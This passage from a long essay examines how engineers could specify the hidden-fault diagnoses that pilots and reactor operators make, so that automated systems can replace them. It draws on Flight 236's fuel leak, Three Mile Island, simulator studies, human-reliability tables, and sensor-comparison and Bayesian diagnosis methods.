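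The troubleshooting requirement applies "when conditions indicate a possible fuel leak". The system then warns the pilot and works through the leak checklist. The requirement does not specify those conditions, which the pilots of Flight 236 failed to recognise. Alves and colleagues offer these requirements only as examples, and say that a real system would need a much more elaborate effort.

Better interviews could fill some of the gap. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, an expert recounts one difficult incident. The interviewer builds a timeline and goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what they expected to see and what a novice would have missed. *Critical Decision Method* (Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 1993) describes interviews of this kind with nurses in neonatal intensive care. The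 nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection but had trouble explaining how. The interviews produced a list of specific signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

An interviewer could presumably have learned as much from the Virgin crew who found their fuel leak in 1997. But the method covers only incidents that somebody remembers, and pilots cannot describe faults they never noticed.

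### Working from faults and documents

In a failure analysis, an engineer supposes that a part fails in a certain way and works out the effects. An engineer who started from a leaking fuel pipe on the A330 could work forward to the cold oil, and would have weeks to do it. An analysis that recorded small effects, as well as those that cross an alarm limit, could therefore uncover inferences that no pilot has ever made, but it would not show which of them a reasonable pilot would make.

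Alves and colleagues suggest supplementing it with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which IMO's MASS Code also lists among its references on risk assessment. Analysts using STPA model people and computers as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as opening the crossfeed valve during a leak. But the work is largely manual, and analysts will find that example only if they think of a leak. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid have developed a similar model of how drivers and automation share control of a car, and tried it on three driver-assistance systems.

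Incident records show what people did, which may differ from what they tell an interviewer, but the records include few of the faults that crews caught early.

Mohan and colleagues found a less obvious source in the diagnostic specifications that vehicle makers already keep. These list every automatic check the software makes on a component, and what the vehicle does if the check fails. Mohan and colleagues wrote ten questions for an expert to answer about each list. The fifth is how a driver would notice each failure today, perhaps from a noise or a jerk, and how an automated driver could detect it instead. The sixth is which checks, such as checking tyre pressure, drivers now perform for latent faults, which do no harm until something else goes wrong.

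They tried the questions on the brakes of Scania trucks, which had more than 700 checks. Setting aside checks for faults elsewhere in the vehicle left about 500. Setting aside those that light only a yellow warning lamp left about 330. Removing checks on the trailer and the brake pedal, and counting repeated checks on each wheel once, left 60. Existing start-up tests could handle about 20 of these, and each of the other 40 became a requirement for the automated driver.

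One check in effect used the driver as a sensor, which few interviews would reveal. If the driver kept pressing the pedal harder, the software treated this as a sign that the brakes were not slowing the truck as they should. Mohan and colleagues proposed that an automated driver estimate the truck's speed and position from its surroundings, independently of the brakes' sensors, and demand more braking in the same way.

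The method can miss faults that the software does not monitor, because only the sixth question covers them. Setting aside yellow lamps is also debatable, since they mostly warned of failures that had not happened yet, which are the ones a careful driver has time to think about. Mohan and colleagues assumed that the truck would test for such failures before setting out. They also warn that the specifications may be poor for parts that were not critical before, such as headlights, which matter more once cameras depend on them.

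### What UL 4600 and the MASS Code require

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives developers a very long list of prompts. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, they range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman, who led the drafting, calls them the "'Did you think of that?' things to consider".

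One reason UL gives for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard is that no human operator is there to respond to faults. Developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and address in it the topics the standard prompts them to consider. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the main contributors, explains that developers may skip topics that do not apply and add others. An independent assessor, who can work for the same company, then audits the safety case for completeness.

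UL 4600's prompts help developers remember what to consider, but the standard does not list what drivers do. According to the ANSI listing, the 2023 edition does not cover human drivers' responsibilities or vigilance. UL notes that the standard also sets no pass-or-fail criteria for safety. For example, a developer has to consider brake faults, but decides how small a fault the vehicle should be able to detect and then has to defend that choice.

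Under IMO's MASS Code, each ship's certificate comes with a task-allocation summary, which describes how people and machines divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The authority that certifies the ship has to approve the summary. The code's definition of a control action includes analysing information, so the summary could assign the diagnosis of each kind of fault to a particular person or system, but it could also assign all fault-finding to an engineer on shore in a single line. If an engineer on a conventional ship does something useful that nobody has written down, the summary won't assign that task to anyone.

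### Five tests for "reasonable"

These methods produce candidates, and someone then has to decide which of them a reasonable operator would manage. Five tests would make the word precise enough for a specification:

1. **Information.** The operator had the necessary readings at the time, in a form that a person could use.
2. **Knowledge.** Normal training for the job covers what the operator needed to know to interpret them.
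3. **Time.** The operator had long enough to notice, think and act. On the road, a response that needs thought can easily take tens of seconds, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. The MASS Code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for anyone who has to take over.
4. **Authority.** The operator could take the resulting action without permission from someone else. An airline captain can divert, but a plant operator may need a supervisor's approval to shut down a unit.
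5. **Agreement.** Most of a group of qualified operators, shown the same readings in the same order and not told the outcome, independently reach the same conclusion or choose the same action.

The table below shows how three possible inferences on Flight 236 do on these tests. The last column is a guess based on GPIAA's judgement of the crew, since nobody has asked a panel about the readings.

| Inference | Information | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Agreement |
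|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:10: about two tons of fuel are missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| 05:21: cold oil means too much fuel is flowing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| 05:33: fuel is leaking, probably on the right | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Likely |

The first row shows why the agreement test is necessary. At 05:10 the pilots had the figures, knew how to do the sum and had plenty of time. But no fuel check was due and nothing prompted one, so few pilots would have done the sum.

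A panel may agree on the action even if it disagrees about the cause. If half the pilots suspected a leak and half a broken gauge, but all of them would have left the crossfeed valve shut and diverted, the specification could require those actions without requiring a diagnosis. Panels need to be fairly large, because even if all ten pilots on a panel agreed, up to about a quarter of all qualified pilots might disagree, at 95% confidence.

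### A full record for the fuel leak

An inference that passes the tests needs an entry in the specification. For the leak on Flight 236, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Fuel is escaping between a tank and an engine |
| Cues | Fuel at departure, fuel on board, fuel used by the engines, fuel in each wing |
| Expected relation | Fuel on board plus fuel used equals fuel at departure, and the wings empty at about the same rate |
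| Observation at 05:33 | 6.65 tons are missing, and the right wing is 3 tons lighter than the left |
| Inference | A leak is more likely than a faulty gauge, and it is probably on the right |
| Time available | About 36 minutes, until 06:09 |
| Action | Leave the crossfeed valve shut, follow the leak procedure and divert |
| Evidence that operators can do it | The Virgin crew did in 1997; the Air France and Air Transat crews did not |
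| Decision | Substitute an automatic fuel sum; accept the loss of the other inferences |

GPIAA estimated that the aircraft would have landed with 5,136 kg of fuel if the crew had completed the engine-leak procedure at 05:45. The leak was losing 13 tons an hour, or about 217 kg a minute, so that fuel would have covered roughly another 24 minutes of delay. Pilots who wanted to land with any reserve would have had less time.

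A designer can *reproduce* the inference in software, *substitute* something else that leads to an adequate action, *design out* the fault or *accept* that the replacement will lack the ability. Here, software can compute the sum continuously and set off an alert, as in Airbus's 2002 modification. An automated pilot would also need a fixed response to the alert, which is to leave the valve shut, start the leak procedure and head for an airport.

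The designer could then accept a system that cannot infer which side is leaking. Had the crew followed the procedure for a leak they could not locate, the aircraft would still have reached Lajes with 3,785 kg of fuel. Knowing the side would have saved about 1,350 kg more, or 16 minutes of normal flying. That difference was unimportant on this flight, but it could matter on a route with fewer airports, which would give the designer a reason to reproduce the inference. Making tubes of different standards impossible to fit together would prevent this particular crack, but other pipes could still leak.

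The evidence is the weakest entry because three crews are too few to show how often pilots succeed, although they do show that success is possible.

### From "see and avoid" to a distance

Engineers have already written down one piece of human judgement in numbers. US flight rules require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and in many cases not to pass unless "well clear" of them. The rules do not define that distance because a pilot can judge it by eye, but a drone has nobody on board to do so.

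For larger drones, the technical standard DO-365 (2017) treats an aircraft as no longer well clear when it is within 450 feet vertically, on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and within about 35 seconds of its closest approach. For small drones, ASTM F3442 (2020) uses fixed distances of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically from crewed aircraft. Researchers chose such values by simulating encounters and estimating how often aircraft that came this close would go on to nearly collide.

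This is a success, because a manufacturer can now test whether a drone keeps its distance without modelling how a pilot decides. But the fixed distance for small drones does not vary with the other aircraft's speed or behaviour. An aircraft closing at 100 knots covers 2,000 feet in about 12 seconds, and one closing at 250 knots covers it in under 5. A pilot would give the faster aircraft more room, or steer further away from one that was flying erratically. DO-365 does take account of speed.

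Pilots who look out for traffic also see other things, such as bad weather, rising ground or ice on the wing. In *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy*, a report for NASA, Vajda and Maris (2021) propose a broader replacement for eyesight called digital flight visibility. It measures how far ahead an aircraft can detect terrain, traffic, weather and obstacles, using all its sensors, databases and radio links together.

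Sensors also produce illusions that human eyes do not. An infrared camera cannot see through cloud, and it may show an aircraft on a runway after the aircraft has left, because the ground where it stood is still warm. A list drawn up by studying human pilots would not include this problem, so a specification also has to cover mistakes that no human would make.

The set of reasonable human behaviours has not been fully written down even for see and avoid. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) still gives it as an example of a human task whose automation requirements are challenging to define.

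### What operators know but cannot say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If operators find faults by tacit knowledge, then engineers who rely on interviews and manuals will miss part of what operators do. Alves and colleagues support this worry, writing that many of a pilot's tasks rest on an implicit "model of the world", built from training, flying hours, common sense and intuition. For example, an experienced pilot will recognise sooner than a novice that a slow loss of airspeed means ice, and how large a loss is significant depends on the aircraft.

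The argument is more limited than it seems, because a specification has to state what the operator achieves but can leave out how. Engineers could put experienced pilots in a simulator, let ice build up on the wings at different rates and record how much speed the aircraft had lost when each pilot reacted. This would give them a number for the automation to match, even if none of the pilots could have stated it. Similarly, a carmaker can require a system to detect brake wear equivalent to 20 millimetres of extra pedal travel without knowing how a driver's foot senses it.

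Skills that nobody knows about are harder to write down, because no one will set up an experiment to measure them. Scania's drivers knew that they pressed the brake pedal harder when the truck did not slow down, but they had no reason to know that the software used this to check the brakes.

Documents also describe steps that people skip. The pilots of Flight 236, for example, did not open the checklist before balancing the fuel. A designer who relied on the manual would assume that pilots take this precaution, while one who relied only on recordings of pilots would leave it out. Safety researchers call what the manual describes "work as imagined" and what the pilots actually do "work as done", and a specification of reasonable behaviour has to draw on both.

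### Inferences without end

Even perfect interviews and recordings would leave a list of reasonable behaviours incomplete. A machine with 200 possible faults has 19,900 possible pairs of faults and more than 1.3 million sets of three, and each may look different depending on the weather or load. Every inference also has exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. For example, missing fuel and an imbalance between the wings point to a leak, unless someone entered the wrong fuel load at departure and an engine is burning too much.

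This is awkward for regulators. Under the FAA's framework, automation that works without any possibility of pilot intervention must choose appropriate behaviour "for all possible operational conditions". But the framework also says that aircraft occasionally meet conditions nobody foresaw, and that pilots have traditionally dealt with them. Koopman and Widen make the related criticism that industry safety standards concentrate on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards.

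A specification can avoid the endless list by stating a capability for a whole class of faults. For example, it could require the system to detect any loss of fuel before it exceeds 3.5 tons, wherever the leak is. That covers every crack in every pipe, because after any leak the fuel burned and the fuel remaining add up to less than the fuel at departure. A leak of 13 tons an hour would set off the alert in about 16 minutes, and a leak of half a ton an hour in seven hours. The threshold is easy to adjust. Lowering it to one ton would cut these times to under 5 minutes and two hours, but it would also bring more false alarms, since a 1% error in Flight 236's departure fuel would be nearly half a ton.

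A requirement can be broader still if it concerns consequences. Vajda and Maris use the term "capability margin" for the difference between what an aircraft can do and what its situation demands. For an aircraft that uses de-icing fluid to protect its wings, the margin could be how many minutes the fluid will last at the rate ice is forming. At 05:33, Flight 236 had 12.2 tons of fuel and was losing about 18 tons an hour to the leak and the engines combined, so it had roughly 41 minutes left. The first engine stopped 40 minutes later. A prediction based only on what the engines were burning would have given nearly two and a half hours. A system that tracked the true margin would have determined that the aircraft had to divert, whether or not it detected the leak.

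A list of fault classes, such as leaks, blockages, stuck valves and false readings, is far shorter than a list of individual inferences. Physics helps detect some of these faults because fluid mass, energy and electric charge are conserved. It is much less help with a wrongly installed part or a wrong software setting, which may not upset any simple balance until it causes damage. Designers can add classes as they learn of them, and the FAA wants them to monitor aircraft in service for conditions they did not foresee, but this doesn't help the first crew or passengers who encounter a new kind of fault.

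For faults outside every class, a specification can require only that the system recognise when its readings fit none of the states it models, and then act cautiously. Someone still has to decide how poor the fit must be before it does so. A system that tolerates too little mismatch will keep diverting healthy aircraft, while one that tolerates too much will attribute a real fault to a computer error, as the Air Transat pilots did.

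## How often and how well humans find hidden faults

The three airline crews who had fuel leaks between 1997 and 2001 are far too few to show how often operators diagnose a hidden fault. There is better data from nuclear power, because reactor operators train in full-scale simulators where researchers can give many crews the same fault.

### Reactor crews whose procedures ran out

In an emergency, American reactor operators follow detailed written procedures step by step. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examines whether they still have to work out what is wrong. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants faced two simulated emergencies during their regular retraining. Some crews were on shift at the time, and others were made up of office staff who had kept their licences. The researchers analysed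 videotapes of 38 runs.

In the first emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure system that cools the reactor into a low-pressure system. The early symptoms looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment building, so the crews ended up following the procedure for that. At one plant, the procedure eventually had a step to identify and isolate the leak, but no instructions for doing so. At the other plant, the leak also spread through a heat exchanger into a third system. That plant had a suitable procedure, but eight of the nine crews could not reach it by following the steps as written.

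In the second emergency, the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. While trying to restore it, the crews opened and closed a relief valve as instructed. The valve kept leaking although the display showed it as closed, and the procedures gave no guidance on finding the leak.

| Hidden fault | Crews who faced it | Crews who explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Leak into the low-pressure system | 11 | 8 |
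| Leak that spread to a third system | 9 | 7 |
| Leaking relief valve, feedwater not restored | 8 | 5 |
| Leaking relief valve, feedwater restored | 7 | 5 |

In the table, 10 of 35 attempts to identify the source of the problem failed, or 29%. Roth and colleagues' estimate that about 10% of crews had difficulty, which they based on at least one crew failing in each scenario, is therefore too low. For the relief valve alone, 5 of 15 attempts failed, and with so few crews the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. None of these failures would have destroyed a reactor, because the procedures would eventually have led the crews to protect the core.

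Several crews succeeded by noticing that expected signs were missing. In the version where the leak spread, five of the nine crews realised early that the leak was unusual, because the reactor was losing pressure quickly but the containment building showed too few signs of escaping water.

For other crews, finding the fault depended on noticing one alarm among many. At the first plant, five crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure system and checked its gauges, and four of them soon identified a problem there. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four found the problem only after a phone call from an instructor playing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. One worked it out from other symptoms and a printout of past alarms, and one never located it.

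The relief valve was harder because its symptoms seem to contradict each other. The valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. When steam escapes through the valve, the pressure can fall so far that water boils in the reactor vessel. The steam this produces pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rises even though the reactor as a whole is losing water.

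One crew saw the level rising and the pressure falling, concluded that the leak had to be at the top of the pressurizer, and shut a backup valve about five minutes later. Another crew saw the same readings, and also saw that the tank collecting the escaping steam had burst. When the supervisor asked where the water in that tank was coming from, an operator replied, "I'm not really missing any yet," and the crew never connected the symptoms.

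A second person often improved the diagnosis. In the first scenario, five crews began with an implausible explanation, and three of them later replaced it with a better one suggested by another crew member. In another run, everyone except the supervisor knew about the relief valve in advance, so they read out the instruments and left the supervisor to reason alone. The supervisor did not find the leak. This is only one trial, but it is relevant to proposals to leave a single pilot in the cockpit.

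### Malfunctions on one flight in five

Aviation has a much larger but less specific count. In 2013 PARC/CAST, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, reported that trained observers on 9,155 normal airline flights had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of them. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues say that these malfunctions required the crew to intervene and that the recovery was seamless in most cases.

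Holbrook (2019) used the figure in a thought experiment in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Jet airliners made 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots also managed malfunctions on 20% of the flights that ended safely, they did so about 48.8 million times.

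If pilots prevented an accident on just one in 157,000 of those flights, they prevented as many accidents as human error contributed to. The second number does not count how many they actually prevented.

However, pilots could probably handle most of these cases with a checklist, without having to infer what was wrong. PARC/CAST found that pilots regularly manage malfunctions using procedures written for the purpose, and it described cases with no checklist, or with several failures at once, as rare. One example occurred in 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 went out of control near Perth. Its software had used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's documentation did not tell the crew how to assess or respond to the upset.

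Nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights were like that. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a simulator experiment by NASA and the FAA, notes that there is little or no quantitative data on accidents that crews have averted. Suppose that one malfunction in 1,000 needed inference, and that one in 100 of those would otherwise have caused an accident. Pilots' reasoning would then have prevented 488 accidents in ten years, more than the number that happened. If only one malfunction in 10,000 needed inference, pilots' reasoning would have prevented 49. Both guesses are compatible with the 20% figure, so that figure is not enough to calculate the net risk.

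The need for inference may be growing. Some airlines and manufacturers told PARC/CAST they were concerned that failures without a procedure were becoming more common, partly because modern avionics systems depend so much on one another. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago and Hansman, 2026) examined failures on large aircraft from 2000 to 2024. Alert messages and system diagrams helped pilots understand failures in simple systems. Pilots had more trouble when several things failed in the autopilot, instruments or navigation, and when the symptoms were subtle or delayed.

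### Diagnosis-error probabilities

Safety analysts need a number for the chance that operators will fail to diagnose a problem, even if the data are poor. The best-known numbers come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. Its standard values for a control-room crew facing a single abnormal event depend mostly on time:

| Minutes since a clear sign of trouble | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
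|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

The handbook attaches wide margins to these values. From 10 to 30 minutes, the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

In the handbook's table, the clock starts at a compelling signal, usually a pattern of alarms, and the crew is assumed to have noticed that something is wrong. With a hidden fault, noticing may be the hardest part, so an analyst who applies the table and starts the clock when the fault begins will be far too optimistic.

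The values also rest mainly on expert judgement. Records of real plant emergencies contained few response times, so researchers turned to simulators. But simulator runs cannot easily confirm such small probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that crews fail less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Simulator studies suggest that the table is badly wrong for difficult faults. In a later international study at Halden in Norway, 14 crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. When the usual radiation alarms indicated the leak, 13 crews succeeded within the 20 minutes allowed. When a broken steam pipe masked the leak and the radiation alarms did not sound, only 7 succeeded within 25 minutes. The limit included time to isolate the leak as well as diagnose it, but a failure rate of one in two is still far above the handbook's value,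 which would be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

SPAR-H, a simpler method published for the commission in 2005, allows for this difficulty. The analyst starts with a 1 in 100 chance of misdiagnosis and adjusts it for the circumstances. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, while plenty of extra time divides it by 10 or 100. Incomplete procedures multiply it by 20 and misleading instruments by 50. A moderately complex problem doubles it, and a highly complex one multiplies it by 5.

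For the leaking relief valve, incomplete procedures and moderate complexity would give 0.01 × 20 × 2 = 0.4, close to the 5 failures in 15 that Roth and colleagues observed. An analyst who judged the problem highly complex would instead get 0.01 × 20 × 5 = 1, or certain failure. One who kept complexity at moderate but also counted the display that showed the valve as closed as a misleading instrument would get about 0.95, after the correction that SPAR-H applies to three or more adverse factors to keep the result below 1. SPAR-H can come close to the observed result only if the analyst happens to choose the right factors.

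### Apollo 12 and Three Mile Island

On 14 November 1969, lightning struck Apollo 12 about 36 seconds after launch and again 16 seconds later. The spacecraft's fuel cells went offline, and the readings in mission control became unintelligible. John Aaron, the flight controller responsible for the electrical system, remembered the same pattern from a test about a year earlier. He had investigated afterwards and learned that low voltage had disrupted the equipment that prepares sensor signals for transmission.

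Aaron recommended switching that equipment to its auxiliary setting, and the crew received the instruction about a minute after the first strike. The commander, Pete Conrad, did not recognise the switch, but Alan Bean did. The readings came back, the crew reconnected the fuel cells, and the mission continued to the Moon.

Aaron recognized a pattern he had seen before and knew from it which switch to use, without needing to know that lightning had caused the problem. His colleagues in mission control did not make the connection, so it is doubtful that one could have expected a competent controller to make it.

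The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had much more time. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors lost its feedwater. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened, as it should, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

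The operators had other evidence. The pressure kept falling while the level in the pressurizer rose. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so the heat did not seem unusual. The tank that collected the steam overfilled and burst, but its gauges were on the back of a control panel. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water when the reactor needed it. They closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes, after a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested it. By then the top of the core was above the water and the fuel was starting to fail. Most of the damage came afterwards, and about half of the core melted.

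By the handbook's values, published four years later, fewer than one crew in 10,000 would take that long. When the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the operators also cut back the emergency water at first, but they identified the open valve much sooner, after about 20 minutes. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which made the delay much less dangerous.

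The relief-valve emergency that Roth and colleagues used closely resembled Three Mile Island, with lost feedwater, a valve that looked closed and a pressurizer that filled as the pressure fell. The handbook allows analysts to assume a lower chance of failure for a "well-recognized classic" that crews have practised, and gives Three Mile Island as its example. Fifteen years after the accident, a third of the crews who faced the leaking valve still missed it. The simulated leak was presumably smaller and harder to spot than a valve stuck fully open, but people who know about a famous accident do not seem to reliably recognise it when it happens again.

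### How the evidence is biased

Successful rescues mostly go unrecorded, which makes operators look worse than they are. Pilots told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to routine disturbances was part of the job, so they had little reason to report it. In the interviews, pilots described watching for changes in the feel of the controls, since an unusual weight might mean that the fuel was out of balance. A pilot who noticed and corrected the imbalance in time would probably have nothing to report.

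Hindsight also makes operators look worse, because accident investigators already know which readings mattered. They can recover the readings much more easily than what people thought the readings meant. PARC/CAST warns that intentions and decisions usually cannot be reconstructed with much confidence.

Simulator studies are biased in both directions. An instructor told Roth and colleagues' crews that the research was about diagnosing challenging emergencies, so they were alert to trouble from the start. A crew on a quiet night shift would probably do worse. But the researchers chose faults that the procedures handled badly, so a 29% failure rate would be much too high an estimate for ordinary malfunctions. They also assumed that a crew had missed a symptom if nobody mentioned it. One shift supervisor saw that the steam-collecting tank had burst and didn't tell the others. That was a failure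 of teamwork, but some silent operators may have understood more than the videotape shows.

These biases don't fully cancel out. The simulator results are best read as a measure of trained people's ability to diagnose difficult faults once they know something is wrong. How often people notice hidden faults during normal work remains largely unmeasured.

### Consequences for the four views

Operators also correct faulty procedures, which can be used to argue for reproducing every human function. Roth and colleagues' crews restored feedwater by an unusual route, then returned to a procedure with a step that would have cut it off again. All eight crews that reached the step skipped it. Another crew noticed that a badly worded step was about to send them to the procedure for a ruptured tube, although no tube had ruptured. Software that followed the same text exactly would have made both mistakes.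 But a faithful copy of these operators would also miss the leaking valve a third of the time, so a requirement to reproduce the function has to include how reliably the machine must perform it.

The equal-safety standard sets a fairly low bar for difficult diagnoses, since a machine that solved three-quarters of them would do slightly better than these crews. It could solve fewer and still meet the standard if it caused fewer accidents than crews do. The acceptable trade-off depends on how often such faults occur, which nobody knows for airliners. A manufacturer that wants to remove pilots therefore cannot assume that pilots' diagnoses are rare enough to ignore.

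Ten of 15 crews found the leaking valve. If the reasonable-operator standard means what most qualified operators would do, the specification should include this fault, though with so few crews the true success rate could be as low as 38%. Majority behaviour can also be a poor guide. While the valve leaked, a written caution allowed the crews to start the emergency water pumps if conditions got worse. Four crews considered this and decided against it because they found no explicit instruction. Starting the pumps could have delayed the return of feedwater, so waiting was not necessarily wrong, but few crews showed signs of weighing this. A designer who copied the majority would build a machine that waits for an explicit instruction even where the procedure leaves room for judgement.

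Defenders of redesign and operating limits can argue that the reactor procedures protected the core whether or not the crew understood the fault. In one run that supports this argument well, a crew that never suspected the valve still started the emergency pumps, because its procedure required this when the cooling water came too close to boiling. Roth and colleagues acknowledge the argument but think operators still need to reason, because nobody can write procedures for every combination of failures.

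The same page of that procedure told crews to start the pumps if the pressurizer level fell below 4%. Five crews reached that limit without a leak, because the water shrank as the reactor cooled. One of them started the pumps, which risked losing the feedwater again. Three others worked out that the cooling explained the low level and left the pumps off.

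## Whether machines can infer hidden faults

The pilots of Flight 236 and the reactor crews who missed a leaking valve had most of the readings they needed. A computer can check such readings every second without getting tired, but it needs a method for working out what the readings mean.

### Comparing sensors

The simplest method is a limit alarm, which goes off when one reading crosses a fixed value. Airbus' *Fuel monitoring on A320 Family aircraft* describes a good example. Each wing tank has three sensors that become dry when about 750 kg of fuel is left, and the crew gets an alert if two of them stay dry for more than 30 seconds. The alert works regardless of why the fuel is low, but it comes late for a leak, which has to drain most of the tank first.

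Comparing sensors can reveal a problem while every reading is still within its limits. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, designed a software copilot for an air taxi. The copilot compares positions from GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movements. It treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that from at least one other sensor. When tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, the scanner and the inertial unit still agree, so the copilot tells the pilot that the GPS is unreliable and gives a position based on the other two.

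This rule fails when two sensors make the same error. Suppose the permitted difference is 10 metres, the GPS is correct, and the scanner and the inertial unit both place the aircraft 30 metres too far east. Those two agree, so the software accepts them and rejects the GPS. This could easily happen if a designer used the scanner to correct the inertial unit occasionally, since an error in the scanner would then spread to the inertial unit.

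Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved mathematically that their design has certain properties, such as never classifying exactly one sensor as reliable. The checking revealed that the software could recommend another sensor without first confirming that that sensor was reliable. But proving that the software follows its rule does not help when the two sensors that agree are both wrong. In this design the pilot can reject the software's judgement, and the aircraft then keeps using the same sensor, a protection that an air taxi without a pilot would lack.

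As with spare pumps, whether sensors can fail for the same reason matters more than how many there are. The A320's low-level sensors are useful partly because they are completely separate from the fuel gauge, so a gauge fault cannot disable them.

### Residuals and the fuel sum

A system can also compare a sensor with a prediction and use the residual as evidence, as in the brake example.

The fuel sum is a simple case. Suppose an airliner takes off with 40 tons of fuel and its engines burn 5.6 tons an hour for three hours:

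- Expected fuel: 40 − 3 × 5.6 = 23.2 tons
- Measured fuel: 21.7 tons
- Residual: 23.2 − 21.7 = 1.5 tons

Neither figure is exact. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of typical error, is 0.3 tons for the gauge and 0.2 tons for the fuel burned. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 tons, and the residual is about 4.2 standard deviations. If they are also normally distributed, a healthy aircraft would appear to be missing at least this much fuel about once in 60,000 checks.

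The sign of the residual is also informative. Airbus describes an A320 whose gauge intermittently showed too much fuel. After one flight, the crew found a discrepancy of almost 3 tons, which the first officer attributed to a direct route and other good luck. But a shorter route cannot explain the discrepancy, because the fuel sum should balance however far the aircraft flies. On the next flight, the aircraft took off with much less fuel than the gauge showed and landed with about 900 kg left.

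Viscotchi and Laporte (2024) explain in *System and Method for Detecting a Fuel Leak in an Aircraft*, a patent held by the aircraft maker Bombardier, that the sum can only reveal leaks between the tanks and the flow meters. If fuel escapes after passing a meter, the system counts it as burned and the residual stays at zero.

Their solution is to compare the engines. Once the aircraft is cruising steadily, the software records a normal fuel flow for each engine. In one version, it reports a leak if one engine's flow, relative to its own normal value, exceeds the other's by more than 10% while the throttles are in nearly the same position. If each engine normally burns 2.8 tons an hour, a leak of about 0.28 tons an hour would trigger a report. Like the air taxi's rule, this comparison fails if both sides have the same fault, for example because a mechanic made the same mistake on both engines.

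### Searching for the smallest set of faults

A residual shows that something is wrong but does not identify the fault. Logical diagnosis narrows down the possibilities. *Local Diagnosis* sets out a version that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1987:

1. Assume that every component is healthy.
2. For each contradiction between this assumption and the readings, list the components that cannot all be healthy. Reiter called such a list a conflict set.
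3. Find every group of faults that includes at least one component from each conflict set, and discard any group that would still do so with a component removed. The groups that remain are the possible diagnoses.

In the fuel example, the missing 1.5 tons means that at least one of the pipes, the gauge and the flow meters is faulty. Suppose one engine's oil is also unusually cold, and the only possible causes are a leaking pipe and a faulty oil sensor. This leaves three diagnoses: a leaking pipe, a faulty gauge together with a faulty oil sensor, or a faulty flow meter together with a faulty oil sensor. A system that looks for the smallest set of faults would choose the leak.

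Preferring explanations with fewer faults is sensible if faults are rare and independent, but two common faults can be likelier than one very rare one. The method can also arrive at the Air Transat crew's mistaken theory of a computer fault. If one computer processes both the fuel and the oil readings, it belongs in both conflict sets. A computer fault is then a single-fault explanation too, and the logic gives no reason to prefer the leak.

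### Weighing the explanations

Bayesian diagnosis adds probabilities. It starts with how common each fault is, then multiplies by how likely each observation would be if that fault were present. Suppose a gauge fault is ten times as likely as a leak beforehand, and both explain the missing fuel equally well:

| | Leak | Gauge fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood beforehand | 1 | 10 |
| Relative likelihood after the 1.5-ton residual | 1 | 10 |
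| Probability of an odd oil temperature | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Relative likelihood after the odd oil temperature | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Based on the residual alone, the odds of a leak are still 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The oil temperature raises them to 50 to 1, or about 98%. If the temperature had been normal, the odds would have fallen only to about 1 to 20, because half of all leaks would leave the oil unaffected.

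These results assume, among other things, that a gauge fault does not affect the oil reading. If a shared computer raised the probability of an odd oil temperature to 0.1 when the gauge was wrong, the odds of a leak would be only 1 to 2.

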